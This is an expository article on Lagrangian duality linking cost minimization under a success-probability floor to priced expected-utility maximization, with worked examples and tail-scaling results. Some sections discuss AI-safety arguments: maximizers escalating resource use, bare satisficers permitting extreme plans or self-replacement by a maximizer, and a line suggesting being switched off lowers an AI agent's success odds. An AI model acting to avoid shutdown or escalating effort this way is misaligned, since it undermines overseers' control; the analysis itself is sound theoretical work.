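# Minimizing cost under a success floor and maximizing at a price: the Lagrangian equivalence and its limits

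## Background: a required chance of success and a price on success

Most undertakings can fail, and extra time, money or effort usually makes failure less likely. Anyone who hands a task to an agent, whether an employee, a firm or a computer program, therefore has to decide how much to spend on reliability. There are two standard ways to turn that decision into an instruction. One is to set a minimum probability of success and require the lowest-cost plan that reaches it. The other is to set a price on success and require the plan that maximizes that price times the probability of success, minus the plan's cost. Lagrangian duality, a part of the mathematics of optimization, shows that under certain conditions each minimum probability has a matching price at which both instructions lead to the same plan. Engineers use this link to compute plans. It also bears on a debate about artificial intelligence,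 in which some researchers hope that an agent told to be reliable enough, and no more, will go to less extreme lengths than an agent told to maximize.

### One task, two instructions

A traveller has to catch a train and must choose how much spare time to allow. She has a few possible plans, each of which specifies everything she will do, including what she will do if something goes wrong on the way. One plan is "take the bus, and hail a taxi if no bus comes within ten minutes". Let π stand for a plan, S(π) for the probability that it reaches the goal, and C(π) for its expected cost, which is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. If the bus costs £2 and comes within ten minutes on nine days in ten, and the taxi costs £20, the bus-then-taxi plan has an expected fare of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = £3.80.

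The success floor, p, is the minimum probability of success that a plan must reach. A floor agent solves this problem:

minimize C(π) over all plans π, subject to S(π) ≥ p.

A priced agent has no floor. It has a fixed price λ (the Greek letter lambda), in the same units as the cost, and solves this one:

maximize λ·S(π) − C(π) over all plans π.

Suppose the traveller measures cost in minutes of spare time and can choose from four plans. The figures below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which each further gain in reliability takes more time than the last.

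| Spare minutes, C | Chance of catching the train, S | 300·S − C | 1,000·S − C | 10,000·S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 230 | 790 | 7,990 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 265 | 930 | 9,480 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 257 | 950 | 9,860 |
| 90 | 0.999 | 209.7 | 909 | 9,900 |

With a floor of 0.95 she allows 20 minutes. With a floor of 0.96 she allows 40, because nothing on the list lies in between. As a priced agent she allows 20 minutes when the price λ is 300, 40 minutes when it is 1,000 and 90 minutes when it is 10,000. At λ = 300 a percentage point of success is worth 3 minutes, so the four points between 0.95 and 0.99 are worth 12 minutes, less than the extra 20 they require, and she stays at 20 minutes. At λ = 1,000 the same four points are worth 40 minutes, so she allows the extra 20.

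The cost frontier c*(p) is the lowest cost at which a plan can reach the floor p. In the example, c*(0.95) = 20, c*(0.96) = 40 and c*(0.995) = 90. The frontier never falls as p rises, because a higher floor can only rule plans out. No plan reaches a floor above 0.999, so c*(p) is plus infinity there, by the usual convention for infeasible problems, which the lecture notes *Lagrange Duality* follow.

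### Constraints, Lagrangians and expected utility

A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet to be a candidate. It differs from a preference in two ways. First, no saving compensates for missing it, so a plan with S = 0.949 fails a floor of 0.95 even if it costs nothing. Second, exceeding it earns no credit, so the floor agent prefers a plan with S = 0.99 to one with S = 0.95 only if the first plan costs less.

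The Lagrangian replaces this hard condition with a charge. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, define it for a general problem, in which one minimizes an objective while certain functions have to stay at or below zero, as a weighted sum of the objective and those constraint functions. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers. For the floor agent the objective is C(π), and the function that has to stay at or below zero is the shortfall, p − S(π). With one constraint there is one multiplier, and the Lagrangian is

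L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ·(p − S(π)).

*Lagrange Duality* describes the step as assigning a price to each violation, which is what the second term does. With a floor of 0.95 and λ = 300, the ten-minute plan falls short by 0.15, which adds a charge of 45 minutes and brings its total to 55. The twenty-minute plan meets the floor exactly, so its total stays at 20. The forty-minute plan exceeds the floor by 0.04, so it gets a rebate of 12 minutes, which a true floor would not give, and its total is 28.

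Multiplying out the bracket gives L(π, λ) = λp − (λ·S(π) − C(π)). The term λp is the same for every plan, so for any fixed λ, minimizing the Lagrangian is the same as maximizing priced success net of cost, λ·S(π) − C(π). However, there may not always be a λ at which the priced agent chooses the same plan as the floor agent. Whether one exists depends on the conditions.

The priced agent also belongs to an older theory. The expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

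EU(A) = Σ P_A(o)·U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The entry's example is the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it has the higher expected utility. The entry then changes the utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Utilities therefore carry more information than a ranking, and so does λ. All priced agents with a positive λ prefer success to failure and a low cost to a high one, but the size of λ determines what they do when these two preferences conflict.

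An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices in every situation maximize the expectation of one fixed utility function over outcomes. The priced agent fits this definition. Its utility for an outcome is λ if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus the outcome's cost, so the expected utility of a plan π is λ·S(π) − C(π), which is what the agent maximizes. The floor agent has no obvious utility function of this kind, because its instruction sets a threshold on the probability of success, which is a property of a plan and not of any single outcome.

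### What happens when only success counts

A simpler instruction than either of these is to make success as likely as possible. The case against it comes mostly from writing on AI safety. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, from an online encyclopedia to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, but the AI still has a reason to do more, because the expected utility of a plan is its probability of success. The AI ranks a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 above one at 0.999, and it prefers to raise the probability further whenever it can find a way. According to the article, the AI uses up all the energy there is if, for every prospect, there is a better one that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy).

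Nate Soares, as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on how to direct advanced AI, told the same story in a talk at Google, using the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. In the text of the talk, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare will keep spending them. It can never be certain, because the cauldron might leak, "full" might mean slightly above the brim, or the broom's camera or memory might be faulty. A deadline doesn't stop the spending, because adding more buckets of water before the deadline still raises the odds.

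The argument needs two premises, and either can fail. The first is that a better plan is always available. Soares writes the broom's program as a rough maximization because a real machine can search only some of its options, and a weak machine may run out of better plans long before it floods the workshop. The worry therefore grows with the machine's capability. The second premise is that the agent's objective doesn't count effort as a cost. The 0–1 score is the priced agent's objective without the cost term, and restoring that term stops the escalation. At λ = 10,000 minutes, raising the chance of success from 0.9999 to 0.99999 is worth 0.9 of a minute, so the traveller will not spend an hour on it.

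Yudkowsky made much the same correction in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* reproduces in abridged form. He observed that a score of 1 or 0 does not imply any finite amount of effort. He then considered a robot whose utility is 1 minus its impact on the world if the cauldron is full, and 0 minus its impact if it is empty. The robot's expected utility is S minus its expected impact, so it is the priced agent with a price of 1 and impact as the cost. He objects to the proposal because of the difficulty of measuring impact, but does not dispute the form of the objective.

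### Why a floor needs a cost beside it

Designers often want such systems to perform a task that has an end. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out orders of limited scope. A bounded amount of effort can complete these orders, and further effort does not keep making the result more desirable. A success floor seems to provide such an end. Arbital considers an agent that may adopt any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. This is a form of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option, and it permits the agent to paint one car and stop.

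A success floor also permits many other plans. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of producing a pink car clears a floor of 0.95, whatever it does to the rest of the world. With the same floor and no cost, the traveller may allow 20 minutes or 90, or camp on the platform for a week. The floor does not rank these plans, so the choice depends on the search procedure that finds them. Arbital points out that taking the highest-ranking option can be as easy for a program as taking a random good one. If the agent can rewrite itself, replacing itself with a maximizer probably clears the floor too. A bare floor therefore still allows extreme plans, although it does not push the agent towards them as a 0–1 score does.

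Minimizing cost determines which plan to choose among those that meet the floor. The traveller must now take the plan with 20 spare minutes, because it has the lowest cost of the plans with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Waiting a week on the platform is ruled out because a lower-cost plan also meets the floor. How much protection this gives depends on whether C counts the things that make an extreme plan objectionable, which is covered in the discussion of AI agents.

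An agent can accept a lower chance of success to reduce cost only if the floor is below the highest attainable probability. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) in effect sets the floor at that maximum. It studies an agent that must reach its target with the highest possible probability and minimizes cost only among the plans that achieve it. Under this requirement, the traveller allows 90 minutes however little she minds missing the train.

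Constraints on the chance of success come from operations research. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) sets out a method for planning over time under uncertainty. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) describes this method as allowing violations of a constraint up to a specified probability. A success floor of 0.95, for example, allows failure with a probability of at most 0.05.

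In robotics, *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the floor agent's problem in almost the same words. Its example is a driverless warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting workers, whose movements it cannot predict. The vehicle should use as little battery as possible while keeping its probability of success at or above a threshold p set by the user. From positions where no policy can reach p, the agent pursues the highest probability it can get. This is one practical way to handle a floor above 0.999, which no option on the list meets.

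They also argue for a floor over a price. Methods that combine success and cost into one weighted score need careful tuning of the weights and, in their view, generally fail to preserve the structure of the original problem. The tuning is hard because the effect of a weight is difficult to predict. A warehouse manager can require that 99 trips in 100 end safely at the dock, but few people could guess from the traveller's table that a price of 1,000 minutes leads to a 0.99 chance of catching a train, because that depends on the whole list of plans and their costs. A suitable weight may still exist even if it is hard to find.

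In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky argues that a fixed limit often implies a price. A hospital administrator has $1.2 million to divide among an MRI machine, an anaesthetic monitor, surgical tools and a $1 million liver transplant for a sick child. She may refuse to put a dollar value on a life. But if no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, he argues, an observer can name a figure X such that she funded everything that cost less than X per life and nothing that cost more. That price comes from her fixed budget and her wish to waste none of it, whether or not she ever thought of a price.

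The floor agent also has a fixed limit and tries to waste nothing. If each success floor likewise has a corresponding price, an observer who knew that price could describe the floor agent as maximizing λ·S − C. It would then be fair to ask what we gain by giving the agent a floor instead of telling it to maximize that quantity.

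## How a success floor turns into a price

If a plan is the best one available at some price λ, then no plan that is at least as likely to succeed costs less. A floor agent whose floor equals that plan's success probability could therefore choose the same plan. The converse is harder to prove, because whether some price leads to the plan chosen under a given floor depends on the shape of the cost frontier.

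### From a price to a floor

Hugh Everett (1963) proved the easy direction in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, for maximizing a payoff under limits on several resources. Falk (1967), in *Theory of Lagrange Multipliers for Constrained Optimization Problems*, restates the theorem for minimizing a cost, which is the floor agent's case. Applied to plans, the theorem is that if λ ≥ 0 and the plan π* maximizes λ·S(π) − C(π), then no plan with a success probability of at least S(π*) costs less than π*.

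The proof takes three lines. Let π be any plan with S(π) ≥ S(π*).

1. λ·S(π*) − C(π*) ≥ λ·S(π) − C(π), because π* is the best plan at the price λ.
2. C(π) − C(π*) ≥ λ·(S(π) − S(π*)), after rearranging.
3. C(π) ≥ C(π*), because neither factor on the right of line 2 is negative.

In the traveller's table, her best plan at a price of 1,000 minutes allows 40 minutes, has a 0.99 chance of catching the train and scores 990 − 40 = 950. Suppose she had overlooked a plan with the same chance that needs only 35 minutes. It would score 990 − 35 = 955, so the 40-minute plan would not be the best at that price.

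The proof holds whatever the plans are and however cost varies with success. The plans can form a short list or a continuous range, and the cost can jump from one to the next. Everett stressed this generality and called his method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution, although it may find none for the problem at hand. One of the *Letters to the Editor* (1965) in *Operations Research* disputed the label, arguing that in some problems with a non-convex objective, each priced problem is easy to solve but there is no visible way to combine the solutions into a reasonable approximation of the answer. This objection concerns how often the method helps and does not affect the theorem.

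The theorem also suggests a way to compute a floor agent's plan. One guesses a price, solves the priced problem, and raises the price if the resulting success probability is too low. The lecture notes *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* compare λ to a knob that one turns until the solution meets the constraint. Raising the price never lowers the chance of success. Let π₁ be best at the price λ₁ and π₂ be best at a higher price λ₂. Because π₁ is best at λ₁, λ₁·(S(π₁) − S(π₂)) ≥ C(π₁) − C(π₂). Because π₂ is best at λ₂, C(π₁) − C(π₂) ≥ λ₂·(S(π₁) − S(π₂)). Since λ₂ > λ₁, both can hold only if S(π₂) ≥ S(π₁).

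When a problem has several constraints, each has its own price, or multiplier, and changing one price can affect whether the other constraints are met. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, observed that Everett had left the choice of multipliers largely unresolved in this case. They proposed using the plans found so far to estimate the next set of prices. A success floor on a single task needs only one price, so it avoids this problem.

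*OmniRouter* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It assigns each of N queries to one of several models, minimizing total cost subject to a floor, α, on average quality. Putting a price λ on quality lets each query be assigned separately, apart from limits on how many queries each model can take. Each query goes to the model with the lowest cost minus λ/N times quality. If average quality falls short of α, the price goes up and the next round favours better models. Everett likewise recommended his method for independent activities because pricing the resources lets each activity be settled separately.

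### From a floor to a price

The harder direction is easier to see in a plot where each plan is a point, with its success probability S on the horizontal axis and its cost C on the vertical axis. The plans with a given priced value v satisfy λ·S − C = v, so they lie on a line with slope λ, and a lower line has a higher value. The priced agent therefore chooses a plan on the lowest line of slope λ that contains one. This is a supporting line, meaning that it touches the set of plans and no plan lies below it. Boyd and Vandenberghe draw the mirror image of this plot because they put the amount by which a plan violates the constraint on the horizontal axis.

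A floor p₀ has a matching price if some line with a finite slope touches the cost frontier at p₀ and lies nowhere above it. This is certain if the frontier is convex and p₀ is below the highest attainable success probability. A curve is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. For the cost frontier, this means that each further gain in reliability costs at least as much as the last gain of the same size. If the slope of the supporting line is λ, then for every floor p

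c*(p) ≥ c*(p₀) + λ·(p − p₀).

The slope cannot be negative, because the frontier never falls as p rises.

The rest is substitution. Any plan π costs at least c*(S(π)), the least cost of reaching its own success probability. The inequality therefore gives C(π) ≥ c*(p₀) + λ·(S(π) − p₀), which rearranges to

λ·S(π) − C(π) ≤ λ·p₀ − c*(p₀).

No plan has a higher priced value than the right-hand side. The floor agent's plan costs c*(p₀) and succeeds with probability at least p₀, so its priced value is at least the right-hand side. It is therefore a best plan at the price λ, and a priced agent could choose it. If several plans tie at that price, the priced agent may choose a different one.

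Whether the frontier is convex depends on the task. Borwein and Zhu, in *A Variational Approach to Lagrange Multipliers*, prove that it is when the cost is a convex function, the possible choices form a convex set and the constraint has a matching convexity property. An agent that can spend any amount of money, with diminishing returns, meets all three conditions. If it spends the average of two amounts, its success probability is at least the average of the success probabilities at those amounts. So the frontier's value at the midpoint of two floors is at most the average of its values at those floors.

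Convexity guarantees a supporting line at every floor, but a given floor has a valid multiplier as long as there is a supporting line at that floor. Borwein and Zhu illustrate this with the function |z| + |sin(πz)|, which gives the lowest value of an objective for each level z of a constraint. The sine term makes the function non-convex, but at z = 0 it has supporting lines with every slope from −1 to 1, and each of them gives a valid multiplier.

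The traveller's frontier is a staircase, so it is not convex either, but each of her four plans is still best at some price. She allows 10 minutes when the price is below about 67 minutes, 20 minutes when it is between about 67 and 500, 40 minutes between 500 and about 5,556, and 90 minutes above that. A different list of plans could easily include one that is not best at any price.

The restriction to floors below the highest attainable probability is a form of Slater's condition, named after M. L. Slater, who worked on the problem in 1950. It requires the floor agent to have a plan whose success probability is strictly above the floor. Without such a plan, the supporting line might be vertical and have no finite slope to serve as a price. If a plan lies to the right of p₀, a vertical line through p₀ has plans on both sides, so it cannot be a supporting line.

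Border (2016), in *Constrained maxima and saddlepoints*, retells Slater's own example of what goes wrong without his condition, which can be recast as a success floor. Suppose an agent can spend any amount x from 0 to 1 and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)². A floor agent with a floor of 1 must spend 1, since spending any less leaves some chance of failure. A priced agent with price λ maximizes λ·(1 − (1 − x)²) − x. For any price above one half, the best choice is x = 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.9 at a price of 5 and 0.99 at a price of 50. The priced agent spends less than 1 at every finite price, because the marginal gain in success probability falls to zero as x approaches 1.

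Border also gives a version of the theorem that holds in such cases. It puts a weight on the original objective, here cost, as well as on the constraint, and the weight on cost may be zero. When it is zero, the agent maximizes its chance of success and ignores cost, like the AI with the pink car. The framework therefore includes an agent that cares only about success, as the extreme case in which the floor is the maximum achievable chance of success and the supporting line is vertical.

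Slater's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a finite price to exist. It fails for the traveller at a floor of 0.999, because none of her plans exceeds it. But her list of plans is finite, so its last step has a finite slope, and any price above about 5,556 minutes leads her to the 90-minute plan that meets the floor.

A floor can be too low to affect the choice. If the traveller has to choose one of her four plans and her floor is 0.7, the ten-minute plan has the lowest cost and already gives her a 0.80 chance of success. Raising the floor to 0.75 would not increase her cost. The frontier is flat there, so the supporting line is horizontal and the price is zero. At a price of zero, the priced agent minimizes cost and chooses the same plan.

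The floor agent's plan cannot have a priced value above λ·p₀ − c*(p₀), so λ·(S − p₀), the value of any success beyond the floor, must be zero. Either the plan meets the floor exactly or the price is zero, a rule called complementary slackness. Everett originally required a plan that met every limit exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion relaxed this so that a constraint with a multiplier of zero can be satisfied with room to spare.

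### What the price measures

The inequality for the supporting line also shows what the price is. Consider a floor p slightly above p₀. Dividing the inequality by the positive number p − p₀ gives

(c*(p) − c*(p₀)) / (p − p₀) ≥ λ.

For a floor slightly below p₀, the same division reverses the sign, and the ratio is at most λ. If the frontier has a derivative at p₀, both ratios approach it as p approaches p₀, so the derivative is both at least λ and at most λ. Hence

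λ = dc*/dp, evaluated at p₀.

This is the shadow price, the rate at which the least cost rises as the floor rises. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove this result in the same way for a general problem. Their formula has a minus sign because they measure how much a constraint is loosened, and raising the floor tightens the constraint.

The price is measured in cost per unit of probability, where one unit is the difference between certain failure and certain success. If the price is $20, the floor agent can save about 20 cents by accepting a success probability one percentage point lower.

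Borwein and Zhu credit the economist David Gale with the clearest explanation of why a price can replace a limit. In an economy that maximizes its output from limited resources, the multiplier on a resource equals the extra output per unit from a small increase in that resource. Charging this amount for the resource gives the right incentive to economize, so the limit can be removed. The tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* gives the example of a firm that must use two inputs in equal amounts. An inspector offers to overlook a small violation of size ε in return for a bribe. The firm would pay at most the resulting increase in its profit, which is approximately ελ, where λ is the multiplier on the constraint.

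At a corner, the frontier has no single derivative, and any slope between those of its two sides can serve as the price. The traveller therefore chooses the same 20 minutes over a whole range of prices. Borwein and Zhu prove in general that the valid multipliers are exactly the slopes of the supporting lines, apart from a change of sign.

The derivative explains the price but is rarely a convenient way to find it. Borwein and Zhu point out that computing it would require solving the constrained problem for a neighbourhood of floors, which is usually harder than solving it once. Adjusting the price until the success probability meets the floor avoids this.

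### The exponential example at a floor of 0.95

Suppose spending x succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−kx), where k measures how easy the task is. Repeated independent attempts produce this curve. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which asks how best to spend money on language model runs, defines the same quantity as the "negative log failure likelihood per dollar". For an attempt that costs c and succeeds with probability q, it is −ln(1 − q)/c. An attempt that costs 50 cents and succeeds with probability 0.393 has a k of about 1 per dollar. Six such attempts cost $3 and all fail with probability 0.607⁶, or about 0.05.

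The formula fits attempts that start together, so all of them cost money even if the first succeeds. An agent that tried one at a time and stopped at the first success would spend less on average, and its frontier would have a different shape. The formula does not fit a single long effort either. The 2026 paper found that an agent working through many steps approached certain success more slowly than independent runs of the same model at equal cost.

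Take k = 1, with spending in dollars. The floor agent with a floor of 0.95 needs 1 − e^(−x) ≥ 0.95, which means e^(−x) ≤ 0.05 and x ≥ ln 20. It spends ln 20, or about $3.00. The same steps for any floor give the whole frontier and its slope:

c*(p) = ln(1/(1 − p)), and dc*/dp = 1/(1 − p).

The frontier is convex because its slope rises with p, and the slope grows without limit as p approaches 1. At p = 0.95 the slope is 1/0.05 = 20, so the shadow price of this floor is $20 per unit of probability.

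Now forget the floor and give a priced agent the price of 20. It maximizes

20·(1 − e^(−x)) − x.

The derivative with respect to x is 20e^(−x) − 1. Setting it to zero gives e^(−x) = 1/20, so x = ln 20, which is a maximum because the second derivative is negative. The priced agent spends the same $3.00 and has the same 0.95 chance of success. Its objective is 16.00 there, compared with 15.29 if it spends $2 and 15.63 if it spends $4. With a 0.05 chance of failure left, one more cent raises the chance of success by about 0.0005, which is worth one cent at a price of $20. Each additional cent after that adds less value than it costs.

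At a price λ above 1, the priced agent spends ln λ and succeeds with probability 1 − 1/λ. At a price of 1 or less it spends nothing, because even the first cent is not worth spending.

| Price λ | Spending | Chance of success | Lower bound on the cost of a 0.95 floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 3.69 | 0.975 | 2.69 |

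By Everett's theorem, each row gives the cheapest way to reach its success probability. The last column is the Lagrangian, x + λ·(0.95 − S), at the priced agent's choice. Each entry is a lower bound on the cost of meeting the 0.95 floor. Any plan that meets the floor has S ≥ 0.95, so its Lagrangian is no higher than its cost, and the priced agent's choice has the lowest Lagrangian of all plans. At a price of 10, for instance, the agent spends 2.30 and falls 0.05 short of the floor, so the bound is 2.30 + 10 × 0.05 = 2.80.

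The dual problem, as Boyd and Vandenberghe call it, is to find the price that gives the highest bound. Here the highest bound is 3.00, at a price of 20. It equals the least cost, a match called strong duality. The bounds still hold when the frontier is not convex, but the highest one may then be lower than the least cost.

Raising the floor from 0.95 to 0.96 increases the least cost by 0.22, to ln 25, or about 3.22. At the price of 20, the predicted increase is 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. This prediction is too low because the supporting line touches the frontier at 0.95 and lies below it everywhere else. The price rises from 20 to 25 as the floor rises to 0.96, so the true increase must lie between 0.20 and 0.25. Lowering the floor from 0.95 to 0.94 saves 0.18, slightly less than the predicted 0.20. For smaller changes the error almost disappears. Raising the floor from 0.95 to 0.951 increases the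 cost by 0.0202, compared with a predicted 0.0200.

### The price as a value placed on success

The priced agent maximizes expected utility, valuing a success at λ minus its cost and a failure at 0 minus its cost. In the exponential example, with a price of $20 and spending of $3, success is worth 17 and failure −3, so the expected utility is 0.95 × 17 − 0.05 × 3 = 16, the same as 20 × 0.95 − 3. The two calculations agree for any plan, because the average of value minus cost equals the average value, λ·S, minus the average cost, C. They would not agree if C were, say, the plan's highest possible cost, because that is not an average over outcomes.

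The same utility can be written as a penalty for failure. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions with uncertain effects. Some states are dead ends, from which the agent cannot reach the goal. In one version of the model, an agent that hits a dead end incurs a fixed penalty D. If every failure incurs this penalty, the expected total cost is C + D·(1 − S), which equals D − (D·S − C). Since D is fixed, minimizing this cost is the same as maximizing D·S − C, so D plays the role of the price λ.

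In the exponential example, a person who would lose $20 by failing should spend $3 to reduce the expected loss to $1.

The paper adds a rule that the agent gives up and incurs a penalty D if the expected cost of reaching the goal from its current state is D or more. If D is infinite, every plan that might hit a dead end has infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank those plans. For that case, the paper proposes first maximizing the probability of reaching the goal, then minimizing the expected cost of the attempts that reach it.

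### Success within a budget

Many real instructions set a budget instead of a success floor. A manager may allow $3 for a task and ask for the highest chance of success for that amount. This reverses the floor agent's problem, because the agent now maximizes S(π) subject to C(π) ≤ B, where B is the budget. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* poses a problem of this form, maximizing the final probability of success for a fixed number of dollars.

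The priced agent solves this problem too if its price is positive. Let π* be its best plan and let π be any plan that costs no more. Line 1 of the proof of Everett's theorem rearranges to λ·(S(π*) − S(π)) ≥ C(π*) − C(π). The right-hand side is at least zero, so π is no more likely to succeed than π*. Therefore π* is both the cheapest way to reach its success probability and the most reliable plan that costs no more than it does. In the exponential example, the plan that spends ln 20 dollars and succeeds with probability 0.95 is optimal for both a floor of 0.95 and a budget of ln 20 dollars.

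The multiplier in the reversed problem is the reciprocal of the price. It measures the increase in success probability per additional dollar, which at this point is 0.05, or 1/20. Minimizing cost at a fixed success floor gives the same point on the frontier as maximizing success at that cost, and the slope of the frontier at that point is the price.

The match depends on whether the budget limits average spending or spending in each run. In the reversed problem above, C is an expected cost, so a plan can overspend on some runs if it saves enough on others. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026), which studies choosing between language models of different cost during a task, has a stricter limit in one of its two settings, where total spending must stay under a cap such as $0.50 in every run. A plan that usually costs $0.10 and occasionally costs $2 can average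 less than $0.50 and still break that cap. The two limits coincide if spending is fixed in advance, as in the exponential example. If spending depends on how the task unfolds, the cap rules out some plans on the frontier, and a price on average cost will not reproduce the cap.

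## How the price behaves as the floor approaches certainty

On a convex cost frontier, the price never falls as the floor rises, but convexity alone does not determine whether the price grows without limit as the floor nears 1, or how fast. Both depend on the task, mostly on how often the rare, expensive bad cases occur.

### A rising price and an unbounded one

Suppose a key lies in one of 100 identical boxes. An agent pays £1 to open each box and has to order them all in advance. Ordering n boxes finds the key with probability n/100. Each box adds 0.01 to the chance of success, so the price is £100 per unit of probability from the first box to the last. The agent can therefore meet a floor of 1 at a finite price, for a total cost of £100.

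The price behaves differently in Slater's example, where spending x between 0 and 1 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)². The least cost of meeting a floor p is 1 − √(1 − p), and the price is the slope of that cost, 1/(2√(1 − p)). It is 2.2 at a floor of 0.95, 5 at 0.99 and 15.8 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the floor approaches 1. The agent never spends more than 1, however, because spending 1 guarantees success.

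The price is the slope of the frontier, so raising the floor from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the cost by the average price over that interval times its width, 0.009. As the floor p approaches 1, the price can grow without limit while the cost stays finite, because the remaining interval shrinks as the price rises. The cost stays finite if the price grows like 1/(1 − p)^a with 0 < a < 1, as in Slater's example, where a = 1/2. If the price grows like 1/(1 − p) or faster, the cost also grows without limit.

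### Cost and price in three tasks

The exponential example, with k = 1, is the borderline case. Its price is 1/(1 − p), and its cost, ln(1/(1 − p)), is unbounded but grows slowly.

A second task is to build enough capacity before demand is known. Demand is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each unit of capacity costs £1, and the task succeeds if capacity covers demand. A capacity of μ + zσ succeeds with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so each floor p fixes a value of z. Raising z by a small dz costs σ·dz and adds φ(z)·dz to the probability of success, where φ is the standard normal density. The price is the ratio σ/φ(z). It rises with p only for floors above one half. Below one half, φ(z) increases with p, so the price falls and the frontier is not convex.

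In the third task, demand exceeds any level x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x. Under this power law, extreme demand is far more common than under a normal distribution. Covering demand with probability p requires a capacity of 1/(1 − p), and the price is 1/(1 − p)².

| Floor p | Exponential: cost | Exponential: price | Normal demand: safety margin | Normal demand: price | Power law: cost | Power law: price |
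|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 20 | 1.64σ | 9.7σ | 20 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 100 | 2.33σ | 37.5σ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 3.09σ | 297σ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The safety margin is the spending above μ, since every floor above one half requires at least μ.

In the exponential example, raising the floor from 0.95 to 0.999 multiplies the price by 50 and the cost by 2.3. With normal demand, the price rises about thirtyfold and the margin less than doubles. A high price therefore need not mean a high cost, because the price is per unit of probability and only a small fraction of a unit remains to be gained near certainty.

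The tasks differ more clearly in their remaining expected loss, λ·(1 − p). In the exponential example it is always 1, because an agent with price λ stops when its chance of failure falls to 1/λ. With normal demand it shrinks slowly, from 0.49σ at a floor of 0.95 to 0.30σ at 0.999. Under the power law it equals the spending, so it grows from 20 to 1,000 over the same range.

The same contrast appears if one sets the price and lets the agent choose how much to spend. At a price of 400, the agent facing the power law spends 20 and the agent in the exponential example spends 6.0. When the price rises to 40,000, the power-law agent spends 200 and the exponential agent spends 10.6. With normal demand, raising the price from 400σ to 40,000σ increases the margin only from 3.2σ to 4.4σ.

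A high price still matters when a single event would remove much of the chance of success, and being switched off could be such an event for an AI agent.

### How the tail sets the rate

Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, ask how much more capacity an electricity distributor needs to halve its chance of excess demand, say from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The answer differs widely across the three tasks above. With normal demand, the margin rises from 3.09σ to 3.29σ. In the exponential example, the agent spends a further 0.69 (ln 2), as it does for any halving. Under the power law, it has to double its capacity.

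Their main theorem covers a wide class of problems with many uncertain quantities and many constraints. Under their regularity conditions, as the permitted chance of failure α = 1 − p goes to zero, the least cost becomes proportional to a power of s, where s is the level that the most heavy-tailed of the uncertain quantities exceeds with probability α. For a supplier who builds capacity to meet demand, that power is 1, so the least cost becomes proportional to s itself.

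When the tails are light, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls off exponentially or faster, s grows roughly like a power of log(1/α). When they are heavy, the probability falls off like x^(−γ), with smaller γ meaning a heavier tail, and s grows roughly like (1/α)^(1/γ). These results describe cost, but where the frontier closely follows such a formula, differentiating it gives the price. For light tails, the price is 1/(1 − p) times a slowly changing factor. For heavy tails, it grows faster, like (1/(1 − p))^(1 + 1/γ).

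If a supplier with heavy-tailed demand doubles its spending, its chance of failure falls by a factor of at most 2 to the power γ. At best, it falls to a half for γ = 1, the power law in the table, and to an eighth for γ = 3. With a light, exponential tail, doubling the spending squares the chance of failure, so 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in a million.

Deo and Murthy checked the rates on an invented network of 5 factories, 50 distribution centres and 100 routes, which had to meet demand at all the centres simultaneously with the target probability. The optimal costs grew at the predicted rates for several light-tailed distributions. For a power law with γ = 3, common solvers could not solve the exact problem, so they plotted an upper and a lower bound, both of which grew at the predicted rate. The theorem predicted the rate of growth better than the level of the costs. In the version with one joint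 requirement, a visible gap remained between the optimal costs and the full asymptotic formula.

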